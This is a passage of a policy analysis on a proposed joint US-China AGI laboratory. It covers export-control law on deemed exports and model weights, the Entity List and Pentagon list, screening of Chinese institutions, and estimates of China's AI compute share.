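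Suppliers can also limit China's access to compute without a new law. In early November 2026, before the remote-access rule, Nvidia reportedly told foreign cloud companies that at least 51 per cent of their revenue had to come from outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). A treaty between governments would not by itself stop a chipmaker from imposing a similar limit on the project's operator.

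The partners could train models abroad and run them in China on Chinese-made chips. Inference suits this arrangement because each copy of a model needs only a small group of chips, unlike a frontier training run. Slower chips would use more electricity, but China has plenty. Chinese companies already divide their work in a similar way. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported in August that each company's licensed H200s were thought to number up to 100,000, and that most had to stay outside the mainland. Domestic chips led the market inside it.

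This reply largely removes the dependence if China can make enough chips. But the project would have to send the weights to China, which would undo much of what Washington gains by hosting.

The partners could instead spread the inference over several countries. If three hosts each had an independent 5 per cent chance of expelling China in a given year, the chance of all three doing so that year would be 1 in 8,000. The real chance would be higher, because every site would use American chips and need American licences, so one decision in Washington could put pressure on all three hosts.

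Having several sites would still give Beijing time, but only if a host defied the United States and refused to turn the machines off. Inference would outlast training without new American parts, because a broken chip would interrupt only the copy of the model running on it. If a tenth of the chips failed each year, 73 per cent would still work after three years. By then much faster chips would be on sale elsewhere, so China's service would slowly fall behind, but that is much better than losing it overnight.

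The partners could discourage a cut-off by agreeing that the side that ordered it would also lose something. For example, the American government could put $9 billion in a bank in a neutral country, and China would receive it if it lost access. The money would cover what China had spent, but China could not use it to buy replacement chips while the export controls lasted. The partners could also make the American share of the cluster stop whenever the Chinese share did. This would hurt the American side less, because American companies own far more compute outside the project and could move their work there.

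China has better leverage outside AI. It processes most of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for motors, weapons and chipmaking tools. After Beijing tightened its restrictions on them in October 2025, Washington agreed to suspend the Affiliates Rule and China suspended the new restrictions. But threats have not always worked. *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 17 November 2026 China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures if the United States enforced the remote-access rule, which took effect two days later. Beijing might also hesitate to restrict rare earths over a dispute about one data centre, since it can use the same threat to protect many other interests.

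None of these replies makes 300,000 chips abroad as secure for China as 300,000 in Shanghai. How much this matters depends on China's alternatives. Chinese companies already have models that trail the best American ones by some months, and Beijing could switch to those if the project cut China off. It would lose a few months of model quality and most of its running copies. If China had few chips at home, losing the copies would be much worse than losing the quality. A Chinese negotiator might therefore accept hosted inference as an addition to a large domestic chip supply, but not as a substitute for one.

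## What could Chinese staff see, and what could they take home?

A Chinese researcher at a joint laboratory in Texas could read the training code, study the cluster and load the model's weights without anyone needing an American licence. Only some technology for designing and making chips would clearly be off limits. The Commerce Department could change this with a letter, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026, but the researcher would still have the knowledge they had already gained.

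### When a conversation is an export

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, anyone in the United States who releases technology or source code to a foreign national makes a "deemed export" to that person's country. Technology means the information needed to develop, produce or use an item. Source code is the form of a program that people write and read. The rule does not cover object code, the form that a machine runs.

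Release happens when a foreign national inspects something closely enough to learn the technology, or when people exchange the technology in speech or writing. Boston College's guide *Key Definitions* lists demonstrations, oral briefings and site visits as typical examples. A chance to look is not enough, and according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* (2026), BIS explained in 2016 that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release either.

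The deemed export rule goes by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Export FAQs* give the example of an Indian who becomes British and then counts as British, even if he keeps his Indian passport. The rule does not apply to American citizens, green-card holders or refugees. Two engineers who grew up in Wuhan could therefore work side by side under different rules. The separate American rules on weapons technology are stricter, because they count every country where a person has ever been a citizen.

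A deemed export needs a licence only if sending the same technology to the person's country would need one. Sending advanced AI chip technology to China does need a licence, but BIS has exempted deemed exports, probably because American chip companies employ many Chinese engineers. The exemption, in the June 2026 text of eCFR's *Regional stability*, applies to the licence requirements for AI chips, the servers that contain them, high-bandwidth memory and many chipmaking tools. The November rule revised the same part of the regulations, so a project would need to confirm that the exemption still applies.

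The exemption has gaps. Older national-security controls cover some technology for designing processors, and American chip companies have long applied for licences to employ Chinese engineers on that work. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added controls on technology for gate-all-around transistors, which TSMC uses in its newest chips, and on the masks for extreme-ultraviolet lithography. Most foreign nationals can work with these without a licence, but Chinese nationals cannot, and BIS reviews applications for China under a presumption of denial. BIS treats a researcher on leave from an organisation on the Entity List as that organisation, so showing them even ordinary proprietary technology requires a licence.

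The EAR exempts two kinds of openly shared knowledge. The first is published technology and software, meaning anything that anyone can get, for example on a public website or at an open conference. The second is the results of fundamental research, meaning science, engineering or mathematics that researchers ordinarily publish and for which they have accepted no commercial or national-security restrictions. The research exemption still applies if a sponsor checks a paper for its own trade secrets or researchers delay it briefly to protect a patent.

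A joint AGI laboratory would probably fail the second test, because the partners would want to keep at least some of its methods secret. Those methods would come under the EAR once the partners decided to keep them secret. The exemption also covers only what the research produces, so a university cannot give a Chinese student restricted chip technology just because the student will publish a paper about it.

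Even without the exemption, methods for training AI models could go to most buyers in China without a licence, as long as they were not for a military or other barred use. These methods are classified as "EAR99", which covers technology that comes under the EAR but has no entry on the control list.

### One working day

Suppose the laboratory in Texas directly employs Chen, a Chinese citizen, on a work visa. She has no ties to a listed organisation.

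When a Chinese staff member reads the training code, the law counts this as a release of source code and treats it as an export to China. The export doesn't require a licence, because the control list has no entry for the code.

The code is running slowly, so she looks up how the chips handle memory. Nvidia's programming guides are public, so the EAR doesn't apply to them. It does apply to a confidential manual on using the chip, but the exemption for deemed exports lets her read one without a license. Only a document on how Nvidia designed the processor could raise a problem under the older controls, and she doesn't need one to write fast code.

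After lunch she studies how the laboratory connects 100,000 chips and keeps a training run going when some of them fail. Technology for advanced AI servers is on the list, but again she can see it without a licence. She could not email the same design to a former classmate in Shanghai or carry it home on a laptop, because either would be an ordinary export requiring a licence, which officials presume they will deny.

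At three o'clock she copies the newest model's weights onto a test machine. Direct access to the weights is probably a release, but it does not currently require a licence. If she only typed questions to a model on a server, she would probably receive no controlled technology, because she would never see the weights or the code.

The model's answers are a possible exception. Frontier models can probably generate technical information that American law controls, according to an analysis in Just Security. If Chen learned from the model how to make a mask for extreme-ultraviolet lithography, she would have received technology that needs a licence, though it is unclear who would have exported it.

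The day ends with a meeting about the laboratory's next chip, which will use gate-all-around transistors. Chen has to leave when the engineers start discussing how to design and make these transistors, unless the laboratory has a licence for her.

Her day in Geneva would be much the same, because American law treats releasing American technology to a Chinese citizen in Switzerland as a "deemed reexport" to China. But methods the laboratory invented in Geneva would be foreign technology, which the law covers only in certain cases, such as when it contains enough controlled American technology.

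### Model weights on and off the control list

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have made it harder for Chen to get an afternoon with the weights. It created a control list entry, 4E091, for the weights of closed models (those whose developers do not publish the weights) trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. That is about 30 times the computing DeepSeek used for V3.

According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, exporting such weights anywhere required a licence. Companies based in 18 places, including the United States, Japan and Taiwan, could use an exception if they met security standards. For everyone else, including China, the presumption was that BIS would refuse a licence. BIS did not control open-weight models. It also left out any closed model weaker than the best open one, because a foreign rival could download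 a better model.

The rule also extended American law to weights trained abroad on American chips. A laboratory in Geneva would have needed a licence to send its own model to Beijing, even if no American had worked on it.

The rule was more generous to staff. Permanent employees of companies based in the 18 places could work with the weights without a licence, whatever their nationality, so Chen could have kept her access in Texas. Switzerland was not among the 18, so a laboratory headquartered in Geneva would have needed a licence for her. An engineer on loan from Alibaba would probably not have counted as a permanent employee of the laboratory, wherever it was based.

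BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The entry stayed in the regulations until the November 2026 rule removed it, Morrison Foerster reports. The extension to weights trained abroad depended on the entry, so it lost its force at the same time.

If BIS brought the control back, the project could still keep an encrypted backup of its weights in Switzerland without a licence, but not in China. Under the EAR, storing an unclassified file abroad is not an export if the file is encrypted end to end to an approved standard and the country is not under an American arms embargo. China is under one. Giving someone the key, knowing that they would use it to unlock the weights without a required licence, would need the same permission as giving them the weights. Beijing could perhaps hold one piece of a divided key without a licence, because one piece alone cannot unlock the weights.

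### The June 2026 letter

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could access its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that this included foreign employees of American companies and cyber defenders in partner countries. The requirement also applied to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

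The dispute was about cyber attacks. Another company, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, called the flaw serious enough to help make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic replied that the workaround had exposed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find.

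The department eased the ban in a letter on 26 June and withdrew it in another four days later. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the first letter, which exempted a list of approved organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos, including for deemed exports. Anthropic's foreign staff regained access at the same time.

The June letter was an "is informed" letter, in which BIS tells a single company that it needs a licence, as it told Nvidia in August 2022. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the letter. The Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a licence for any item under its jurisdiction if there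 is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence users in China, Russia and certain other countries. Neither ground requires an entry on the control list, so the department could act while 4E091 was not being enforced, and it could act again now that the entry is gone.

Lawyers doubted the letter was sound. Section 744.22 concerns particular countries, but the letter applied equally to Canadians and Russians. BIS had also told companies for years that using software on a distant server was not an export. If it were, the House of Representatives would not have needed to pass the Remote Access Security Act in January. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. The department withdrew the controls a week later, which probably left the court with little to decide.

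Most of these objections would be weaker for a joint laboratory. Chen is a citizen of one of the countries that section 744.22 names, and she handles the weights instead of sending questions to a server. Rozenshtein considers weights the cleanest fit for export controls. He writes that controlling them would not affect ordinary users but would affect the developer's own foreign employees. A letter that kept Chinese staff in Texas away from the project's weights would therefore have a stronger legal basis than the one Anthropic received, though the department would still have to show a risk that the model would reach Chinese military intelligence. Weights that a foreign laboratory had trained in Geneva would be harder to control, because they might not be under American jurisdiction.

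The department can also act quickly. S&P Global (2026) reports that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the Anthropic letter and did not need to. *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) asks whether a general control would go through public comment and interagency review, which it says the statute requires.

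The government has since built a system for reviewing new models before release. Participation is voluntary in theory, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) describes it as a de facto licensing system. The administration had not published the framework when Conner wrote, and the paper lists as an open question whether it bars companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, a joint project would need an exception to give Beijing a finished model, even though the export control list no longer covers model weights. A president who supported the project could arrange an exception, but a later president could end it.

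### What nobody can count or recall

An exporter can count chips, test a sample and stop sending spare parts, but none of these measures can control what Chen knows after a year. She knows which experiments failed, how to mix the training data and how to tell early that a run is going wrong. In its old guidance, BIS justified screening foreign staff on the grounds that there is "no more effective way of disclosing sensitive technical information" than working side by side.

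Technology of American origin stays under the EAR wherever it goes, so a Chinese staff member who returned to Shanghai would need a licence to teach colleagues there the design of a listed server, though in practice nobody would hear the conversation. She could teach them training methods freely because those are not listed.

Know-how can also substitute for chips. Suppose Chen learns a method that halves the compute needed to train a model of a given quality. A Chinese company with 100,000 chips could then do training that used to take 200,000. Washington might have spent years trying to keep the company from getting another 100,000 chips, and this equivalent gain would not appear in any licence application.

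The loss has limits. Training methods go out of date quickly, so although China would keep the ones it had learned, ending the project would cut it off from new ones. Chinese companies also have able researchers, and a secret they would have found within half a year would save them at most half a year. But if the secret concerned the step to AGI itself, even a few months might matter a great deal.

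The partners could divide the work into compartments, as Hausenloy and his co-authors suggest for their consortium, so that no one person learned everything. This would protect against a single employee who left for a rival company, but would do little against a government. If 60 of the laboratory's 300 researchers were Chinese and the partners spread them evenly over six compartments, Beijing would have ten people in each and could combine what they knew by talking to them. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges citizens to assist intelligence work, so American security officers would assume this was happening. The same plan requires staff to promise not to do similar work after leaving, but that promise would have little effect in China unless the government chose to enforce it.

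### If leakage is the purpose

Goldstein and Salib want both countries to have the same best model, so a Chinese researcher who took home the method for building it would take nothing the United States meant to keep to itself. On their view, a laboratory that hid its methods from its own Chinese staff would defeat its own purpose.

That is persuasive as long as the laboratory is the only serious programme. But suppose both countries also train models outside it. As an illustration with invented numbers, which the reasoning doesn't depend on, say the United States has ten times as many chips as China for this work and its methods get three times as much out of each chip. Its effective lead is then 30 to 1. Once the laboratory's staff have taught each other everything they know, the methods are equal and the lead falls to 10 to 1. The United States has permanently lost its advantage in know-how,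 and its remaining lead comes entirely from hardware.

Sharing know-how would therefore make the chip controls more important to Washington. An American official could accept the leak because the controls were still in place, and would then be less willing to trade them away. Beijing would see that it had gained methods it lacked the chips to use fully.

Secret programmes are a harder problem for the proposal, because they can use everything the laboratory produces and contribute nothing. American companies could keep their best ideas for themselves, and China could do the same with a smaller cluster, starting from the laboratory's weights. Better methods from the laboratory would also make a Chinese programme easier to hide, because it would need fewer chips for the same result. A limit on training runs, such as Forethought's 10²⁷ operations, would therefore have to fall as the shared methods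 improved.

Goldstein and Salib would answer that if the laboratory has most of the world's compute, a secret rival should not be able to overtake it. But the rival only has to improve on the laboratory's latest model, which takes far less compute than building one from scratch. The laboratory would have to release new models often enough that private improvements to the old ones soon lost their value.

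Mixed staff would give both sides some warning of a secret programme. Few people can lead a frontier training run, and colleagues would notice if several of them stopped coming to work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov suspected an American atomic bomb project partly because papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from Western journals. A secret programme that used people who had never worked at the laboratory would be harder to spot, but it would have less know-how.

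### What China would let its researchers do

Beijing also restricts what its citizens can share. China's Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, covers Chinese citizens who provide controlled items to foreigners, much like the American rule on deemed exports. A separate catalogue lists technologies that companies may not export or may export only with permission. In August 2020, while Washington was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok, Beijing added recommendation algorithms and several speech and text technologies to those that need permission. These entries concern particular uses of AI, so much of what a Chinese engineer would bring to a training run probably needs no permission today, though the government could add more entries as easily as it added these.

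Beijing has used these powers as leverage in business deals. In January 2026, after Meta agreed to buy Manus, an AI company whose Chinese founders had moved it to Singapore, China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with the rules on technology exports. Beijing has been more flexible over TikTok, whose new American owners license the recommendation algorithm from ByteDance. A joint project that the Chinese leadership had approved would presumably get the permissions it needed.

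Travel may be the bigger obstacle. In early 2025 Chinese authorities reportedly advised leading AI researchers and founders to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets. DeepSeek reportedly restricted some employees' travel and held their passports. A government with these worries might send capable but junior people to Texas and keep its best researchers at home. The United States would then teach more than it learned, and the Chinese staff would contribute less to the project.

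Chinese researchers could take part from Beijing instead, but the American exemption for deemed exports would not cover them there. If Chen opened the server design on a screen in Beijing, the laboratory would be exporting it to China, and officials would review the license with a presumption of denial. She could still work on the training code, which is not on the control list. A site in Geneva would suit both sets of rules better. Chinese staff could see nearly everything there that they could see in Texas, and Beijing would not have to send its best researchers to the United States.

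## Which Chinese institutions could take part?

Under American law, a Chinese researcher's employer can matter more than their nationality. Chen's laboratory in Texas needed no licence to show her the training code because it employed her directly, but it would have needed one if Zhipu, a Beijing AI company, had sent her on loan. Zhipu is on the Entity List, along with Huawei, SMIC and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), but DeepSeek and Alibaba are not.

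### How the Entity List works

BIS first published the Entity List in February 1997 to warn exporters about organisations that might pass goods to weapons of mass destruction programmes. According to BIS's *Entity List* page, the grounds for listing have since widened to any activity contrary to American national security or foreign policy interests.

Officials need "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that an organisation has taken part in such activities or poses a significant risk of doing so. BIS's *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities* gives examples, including certain weapons work and misleading American inspectors. An organisation can also be put on the list because its government keeps blocking American inspections, which the organisation may be unable to prevent.

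BIS can add a company to the Entity List because of risk alone. In late November 2026 it listed Megaspeed, the Singapore chip buyer, and six other companies in South-East Asia. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS cited a significant risk of diversion without alleging that any diversion had occurred.

A listing usually covers every item subject to the EAR, down to laptops and unpublished technical notes, and almost no licence exceptions apply. This changes little for advanced chips, because sales to any Chinese company already need a licence. It matters much more for know-how, because the project could normally teach its training methods to DeepSeek without a licence, but not to Zhipu.

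The list restricts only what others send to a listed organisation. Zhipu could give the project its model weights, data and unpublished methods, but the Americans would need a licence to send unpublished technical advice back. Without a licence, a listed institution could contribute but would learn only what the project made public, so it would have little reason to take part.

A committee chaired by the Commerce Department decides which organisations go on the list. The State, Defense and Energy departments also have seats, and the Treasury joins where appropriate. A majority can add an organisation, but BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* requires a unanimous vote to remove or change an entry. The Defense Department alone could therefore keep a Chinese institution on the list, unless the dispute went to more senior officials who overruled it.

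A listed organisation can request removal in writing, and BIS estimates that the paperwork takes 15 hours. BIS may remove the organisation if it has stopped the activity and is unlikely to resume, or if it no longer poses a significant risk. Removal can take a long time. Ben-Gurion University in Israel was on the original 1997 list and stayed there until December 2020.

Diplomacy can help get an institution off the list. In January 2025 the committee removed three Indian nuclear organisations, including the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, which helped develop India's nuclear weapons. The Federal Register notice cites joint energy research as a reason and mentions a commitment between the two countries' leaders. The committee kept Indian nuclear facilities on the list if they were outside international safeguards. It could treat a Chinese institution the same way, removing the institution but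 keeping its military laboratories on the list. But Washington wanted India as a partner, and the same notice added Zhipu to the list.

### Which AI organisations are listed?

| Organisation | When BIS listed it | Reason BIS gave | Starting position on licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei and 68 affiliates outside the United States | May 2019 | An American indictment for violating sanctions on Iran | Presumption of denial |
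| SMIC and ten related companies | December 2020 | Military-civil fusion and dealings with China's military industry | Presumption of denial for items needed only for chips at 10 nanometres or below; case by case for the rest |
| Ten Zhipu companies | January 2025 | Advancing China's military modernisation through AI research | Presumption of denial |
| BAAI | March 2025 | Developing large AI models and advanced chips for defence purposes | Presumption of denial |
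| Six Inspur subsidiaries | March 2025; the parent in March 2023 | Helping Inspur develop supercomputers for military use | Policy of denial |

The table gives the terms at the time of listing. BIS has since tightened some of them, including those for Huawei and SMIC.

BIS published much more evidence against Huawei than against the AI developers. BIS's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) describes a 13-count indictment, whereas the notice on Zhipu gives its reasons in one sentence and names no contract, weapon or military customer. The evidence may be classified, but Zhipu would still find it hard to show that it had stopped doing something BIS had not described.

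Both AI developers objected. Zhipu said it had always developed AI to the highest safety standards (Yicai Global, *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist*). BAAI, a non-profit institute, said its research was public and that it took part in international talks on AI safety (Cheng, 2025, *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*). Neither reply rules out military work, but both organisations have a record on safety. Zhipu signed the safety commitments that leading AI companies made in Seoul in 2024, and BAAI helped host a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists on AI risks that year. The list therefore excludes two of the Chinese organisations that a safety-focused project would most want to invite.

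An interagency committee approved DeepSeek for blacklisting in 2025, along with the memory-chip maker CXMT and others, according to a Reuters report described in Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026). The Trump administration held back more than 100 such listings to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. DeepSeek could therefore join a project today, but BIS could end its participation by publishing the listing that the committee has already approved.

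### The Pentagon's list

Section 1260H of the 2021 defence act requires the Defense Department to publish a separate list of "Chinese military companies". The June 2026 edition includes Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, SMIC, Inspur and SenseTime, but not Zhipu, BAAI or DeepSeek. Takshashila Institution's *An Updated 1260H List* counts 188 companies and subsidiaries, up from 134 in 2025.

Being on this list does not trigger an export licence requirement. Since 30 June 2026 the Defense Department has generally been unable to sign contracts with listed companies, though Cleary Gottlieb (2026), a law firm, expects the immediate effect to be limited. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, warns that listing may also lead exporters to conclude that a company is a military end user, in which case some goods would need a licence. It may also make the Treasury more likely to restrict American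 investment in the company.

The Defense Department could not hire Alibaba for a joint project, but the Energy Department could. The political consequences would be greater than the legal ones. FDD's *Updated Pentagon List Targets China's Military-Civil Fusion Program* (2026) quotes John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, calling the Pentagon's list a warning to American businesses and "all levels of government".

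The Department of Defense designates Chinese military companies for broad reasons. Its *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) lists Alibaba because of an indirect affiliation with the agency that oversees state-owned companies and an affiliation with the industry ministry. The notice contains no allegation that Alibaba has built anything for the army. Some smaller companies are listed partly because the Chinese government named them "Little Giants", a title it has given to thousands of specialised firms.

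### Companies that listed companies own

A listing normally covers only the organisations it names, which a company can exploit. After BIS listed Inspur Group in 2023, Intel and IBM soon resumed business with its subsidiaries, according to TechRepublic's *China's AI Ambitions Curbed as US Cracks Down on Military-Linked Tech Firms*. One subsidiary moved its registered address to a location about two kilometres from its parent's. BIS listed six of the subsidiaries in 2025.

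The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 made this kind of extension automatic. Under the rule, a company counts as listed if listed organisations together own at least 50 per cent of it (BIS 2025). The rule also applies through chains of ownership. If Huawei owned half of one company, and that company owned half of another, both would count as listed, even though Huawei's indirect stake in the second was only 25 per cent.

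If the joint laboratory were a Geneva company owned 30 per cent by Zhipu and 20 per cent by Huawei, their combined 50 per cent stake would make it count as listed, and an American company would need a licence to send it even an ordinary server. If Huawei sold one percentage point to an unlisted university, the laboratory would no longer meet the ownership test. An equal merger like the one Goldstein and Salib propose would be exactly at the threshold if the Chinese partner were on the list. Registering the laboratory in the United States would probably avoid the problem, because BIS cannot put American companies on the Entity List.

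Exporters would also need a licence if they knew of a listed owner but could not determine its share, according to International Trade Insights (2025). This could be an obstacle in China, where state investment often passes through several layers of funds. The laboratory could ask the committee to exempt it from its owner's listing, but changing an entry takes a unanimous vote.

BIS suspended the rule in November 2025, and the suspension runs until 10 January 2027. The rule will return after that unless BIS extends the suspension again. Even then, it would miss some subsidiaries, perhaps including Inspur's main server company, because the parent owns only about a third of it.

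### Can a Chinese laboratory be civilian?

Xi Jinping made military-civil fusion a national strategy in 2015, and in 2017 the Communist Party created a commission, led by Xi, to direct it. The State Council's AI plan of July 2017 calls for regular coordination between universities, companies, research institutes and military organisations, so that advances can move in both directions. The term "military-civil fusion" has become much rarer in official documents since about 2021. Officials now speak of an "integrated national strategic system", which may be mostly a change of name.

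In the SMIC case, American officials described the policy as an effort to remove barriers between China's civilian and military sectors, according to the law firm Cooley (2020). Procurement records give this view some support. Ryan Fedasiuk and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied 343 of the Chinese military's AI contracts from 2020 and found that most suppliers were private companies founded after 2010. Only 8 per cent of the 273 suppliers were on American export-control or sanctions lists. A company may therefore be unlisted only because BIS hasn't examined it.

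Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai argued in a 2021 report for the Center for a New American Security that Americans had overstated the policy's reach. In their view, the policy was often an aspiration that met bureaucratic resistance, and the Party would hardly have needed a campaign to promote it if private companies already shared everything with the army.

Evidence that the army uses a model can also mislead, because anyone can download an open-weight model. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool on Meta's Llama, but this did not mean that Meta was working for Beijing. A rule against any military work would also exclude the leading American companies, since the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each in 2025.

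Much of the disagreement depends on what "civilian" means. If it means having no military customers, some Chinese laboratories could qualify, and auditors could check their contracts. If it means being able to refuse the Party's demands, probably none would qualify, and an audit would not help. American officials who use the second definition would reject every Chinese partner, so a joint project is possible only if they accept the first and rely on other safeguards.

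### Screening four candidates

Suppose the United States and China are both members of a project in Geneva. No chips go to China, but each participating institution sends staff and learns the project's unpublished methods. The table shows what four candidates would need to take part.

| Candidate | Current status | Permission to learn the methods | Undertakings and audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private laboratory: DeepSeek | On neither list; officials approved it for the Entity List in 2025 | No licence, unless BIS lists it or the use is military | A ban on military use of the methods; checks on customers and contracts |
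| State university: Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications | On the Entity List since 2020 | Delisting or a licence | Separation from weapons research; checks on joint laboratories |
| State-backed institute: BAAI | On the Entity List since 2025 | Delisting or a licence | Evidence that any defence work has ended |
| Newly created body | On neither list | No licence, unless BIS considers it a front for a listed body | Checks on owners, past employers and where staff go next |

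The rules on chips and remote access would apply to all four.

DeepSeek has the easiest legal position but also the least secure. It would want the US to promise in writing not to list it during the project, except for new misconduct. Even if DeepSeek stays unlisted, exporters would need a licence to send it certain goods if it counted as a military end user, which BIS defines to include anyone whose work is intended to support military uses. An audit of DeepSeek's contracts would therefore protect its American partners as well as reassure officials.

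The university would be harder to include because BIS's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020) states that the university takes part directly in developing and producing advanced weapons. A promise to keep the project's methods out of one department would mean little if colleagues nearby designed missiles. Washington could more easily accept an unlisted university such as Tsinghua, although Tsinghua also announced a laboratory for military-civil fusion in 2017. Following the Indian precedent, Washington could admit the university and list the laboratory.

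BAAI is probably the best candidate for delisting. The stated objection is to particular work, which BAAI could stop, and the committee could remove it from the list on condition that inspectors had access to its projects and accounts. If the committee could not agree unanimously, BIS could license specific exchanges instead. Licensing would be easier to defend in Congress than delisting but more humiliating for Beijing, because BAAI would stay on the list.

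Audits inside China would need Beijing's consent. Chinese law forbids organisations to give data stored in China to foreign law-enforcement agencies without official approval. But Beijing gave way on a similar question in 2022, when Chinese companies risked delisting from American stock exchanges. After years of refusal, it let American regulators inspect the companies' audit files in Hong Kong. Those inspections covered accounting work, though, and a search for military contracts would be far more sensitive.

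### Would a new body solve the problem?

A new institute would avoid the legal obstacles most easily. It would have no military past, and if the central government owned it directly, the Affiliates Rule would not apply. The project could ban military contracts in the institute's charter, open its accounts to inspectors and house it in its own building. BIS could approve it in advance as a validated end user, but BIS's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748* requires a unanimous vote to grant that status and only a majority to withdraw it.

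The institute would probably recruit some of its staff from organisations that BIS has listed or considered listing, because many of China's experienced researchers work there. If Zhipu lent the institute 30 engineers and kept paying them, they would in effect still work for Zhipu. BIS could then tell exporters that they need a licence to supply the institute, on the grounds that it poses an unacceptable risk of acting as an "agent, front, or shell company" for a listed organisation.

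If the engineers resigned from Zhipu, the new body would be more than a disguise for the company, which would lose 30 good people and could not direct their work. They might go back later with what they had learned, but many of those methods would be out of date if they had to wait two years before rejoining a listed organisation, a rule only Beijing could enforce.

A new body can therefore keep money, equipment and current methods away from a listed organisation, provided that its staff actually leave that organisation. This does not resolve the objection that the Chinese state would benefit. If the project gave Beijing a finished model, Beijing could immediately pass it to the army, whichever institute had sent the researchers.

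### Would Beijing let Washington choose its delegates?

Beijing objects to the Entity List, and its foreign ministry accuses Washington of abusing it to suppress Chinese companies. If Beijing let the list guide who may represent China, it would seem to accept the list as legitimate. It might instead nominate Zhipu or Huawei first and make their removal from the list a condition of joining.

In April 2025 China also put 11 American organisations on its own "unreliable entity list", which barred them from trade with China and new investment there. In November, Beijing extended the suspension of those measures by two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026). Either government could therefore use a list to exclude the other's preferred partners.

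ITER, the fusion project, largely lets its members choose which institutions take part. The Southwestern Institute of Physics, which works on parts of the reactor for China, belongs to China National Nuclear Corporation, a company on the Pentagon's list. The United States has remained a member anyway, but it has less to fear from ITER than from a joint AGI project, because ITER's fusion research has little direct military use and the members already share the results.

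An AGI project would need some form of vetting, and Beijing would accept it more easily if it applied to both sides. The 1987 arms-control treaty on intermediate-range missiles offers a model. The United States and the Soviet Union each proposed a list of inspectors and could object to individual names on the other's list. In an AGI project, each government could nominate 90 researchers for 60 places, and the other could reject up to 30 without giving reasons. Washington could reject researchers it suspected of military work, and Beijing could reject Americans who had worked for the Pentagon.

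Beijing would probably accept a reciprocal veto over individuals, since it already accepts that foreign governments can refuse visas. A veto over institutions would be harder for Beijing to accept, because it would let Washington decide which Chinese organisations gained from the project. The two governments could avoid the question of a veto by agreeing privately on the institutions before either announced a list, so that neither had to reject the other's choice in public.

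## How much do the controls hold back Chinese AI?

Beijing might accept American vetting of its institutions if the project brought it enough computing power. How much it would concede depends on how much the controls hold it back. Chinese companies have a small fraction of the compute that American companies have, and China's chip factories are unlikely to make up the difference before 2030. Yet the best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones, and part of the compute shortage would exist even without the controls.

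### China's share of the world's compute

Analysts usually count compute in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's speed by that of Nvidia's H100. Their estimates of China's share of the world total differ by a factor of three. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Chinese companies held just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that about 10 per cent of the world's compute has ended up in China since 2022, against 72 per cent in the United States. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts China's share at about 15 per cent.

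Estimates of China's AI compute differ in large part because they count different chips. Epoch AI's figures imply that by the end of 2025 China had legally imported or made about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, or 6 per cent of the roughly 20 million worldwide. Adding Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips gives about 1.9 million, or 9 per cent. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also counts chips that Chinese companies rent abroad and estimates 2.8 million, or 14 per cent, with a range from 1.8 to 4.8 million. If the two estimates are comparable, about a third of China's compute was rented, and the November 2026 rule has put that third at risk.

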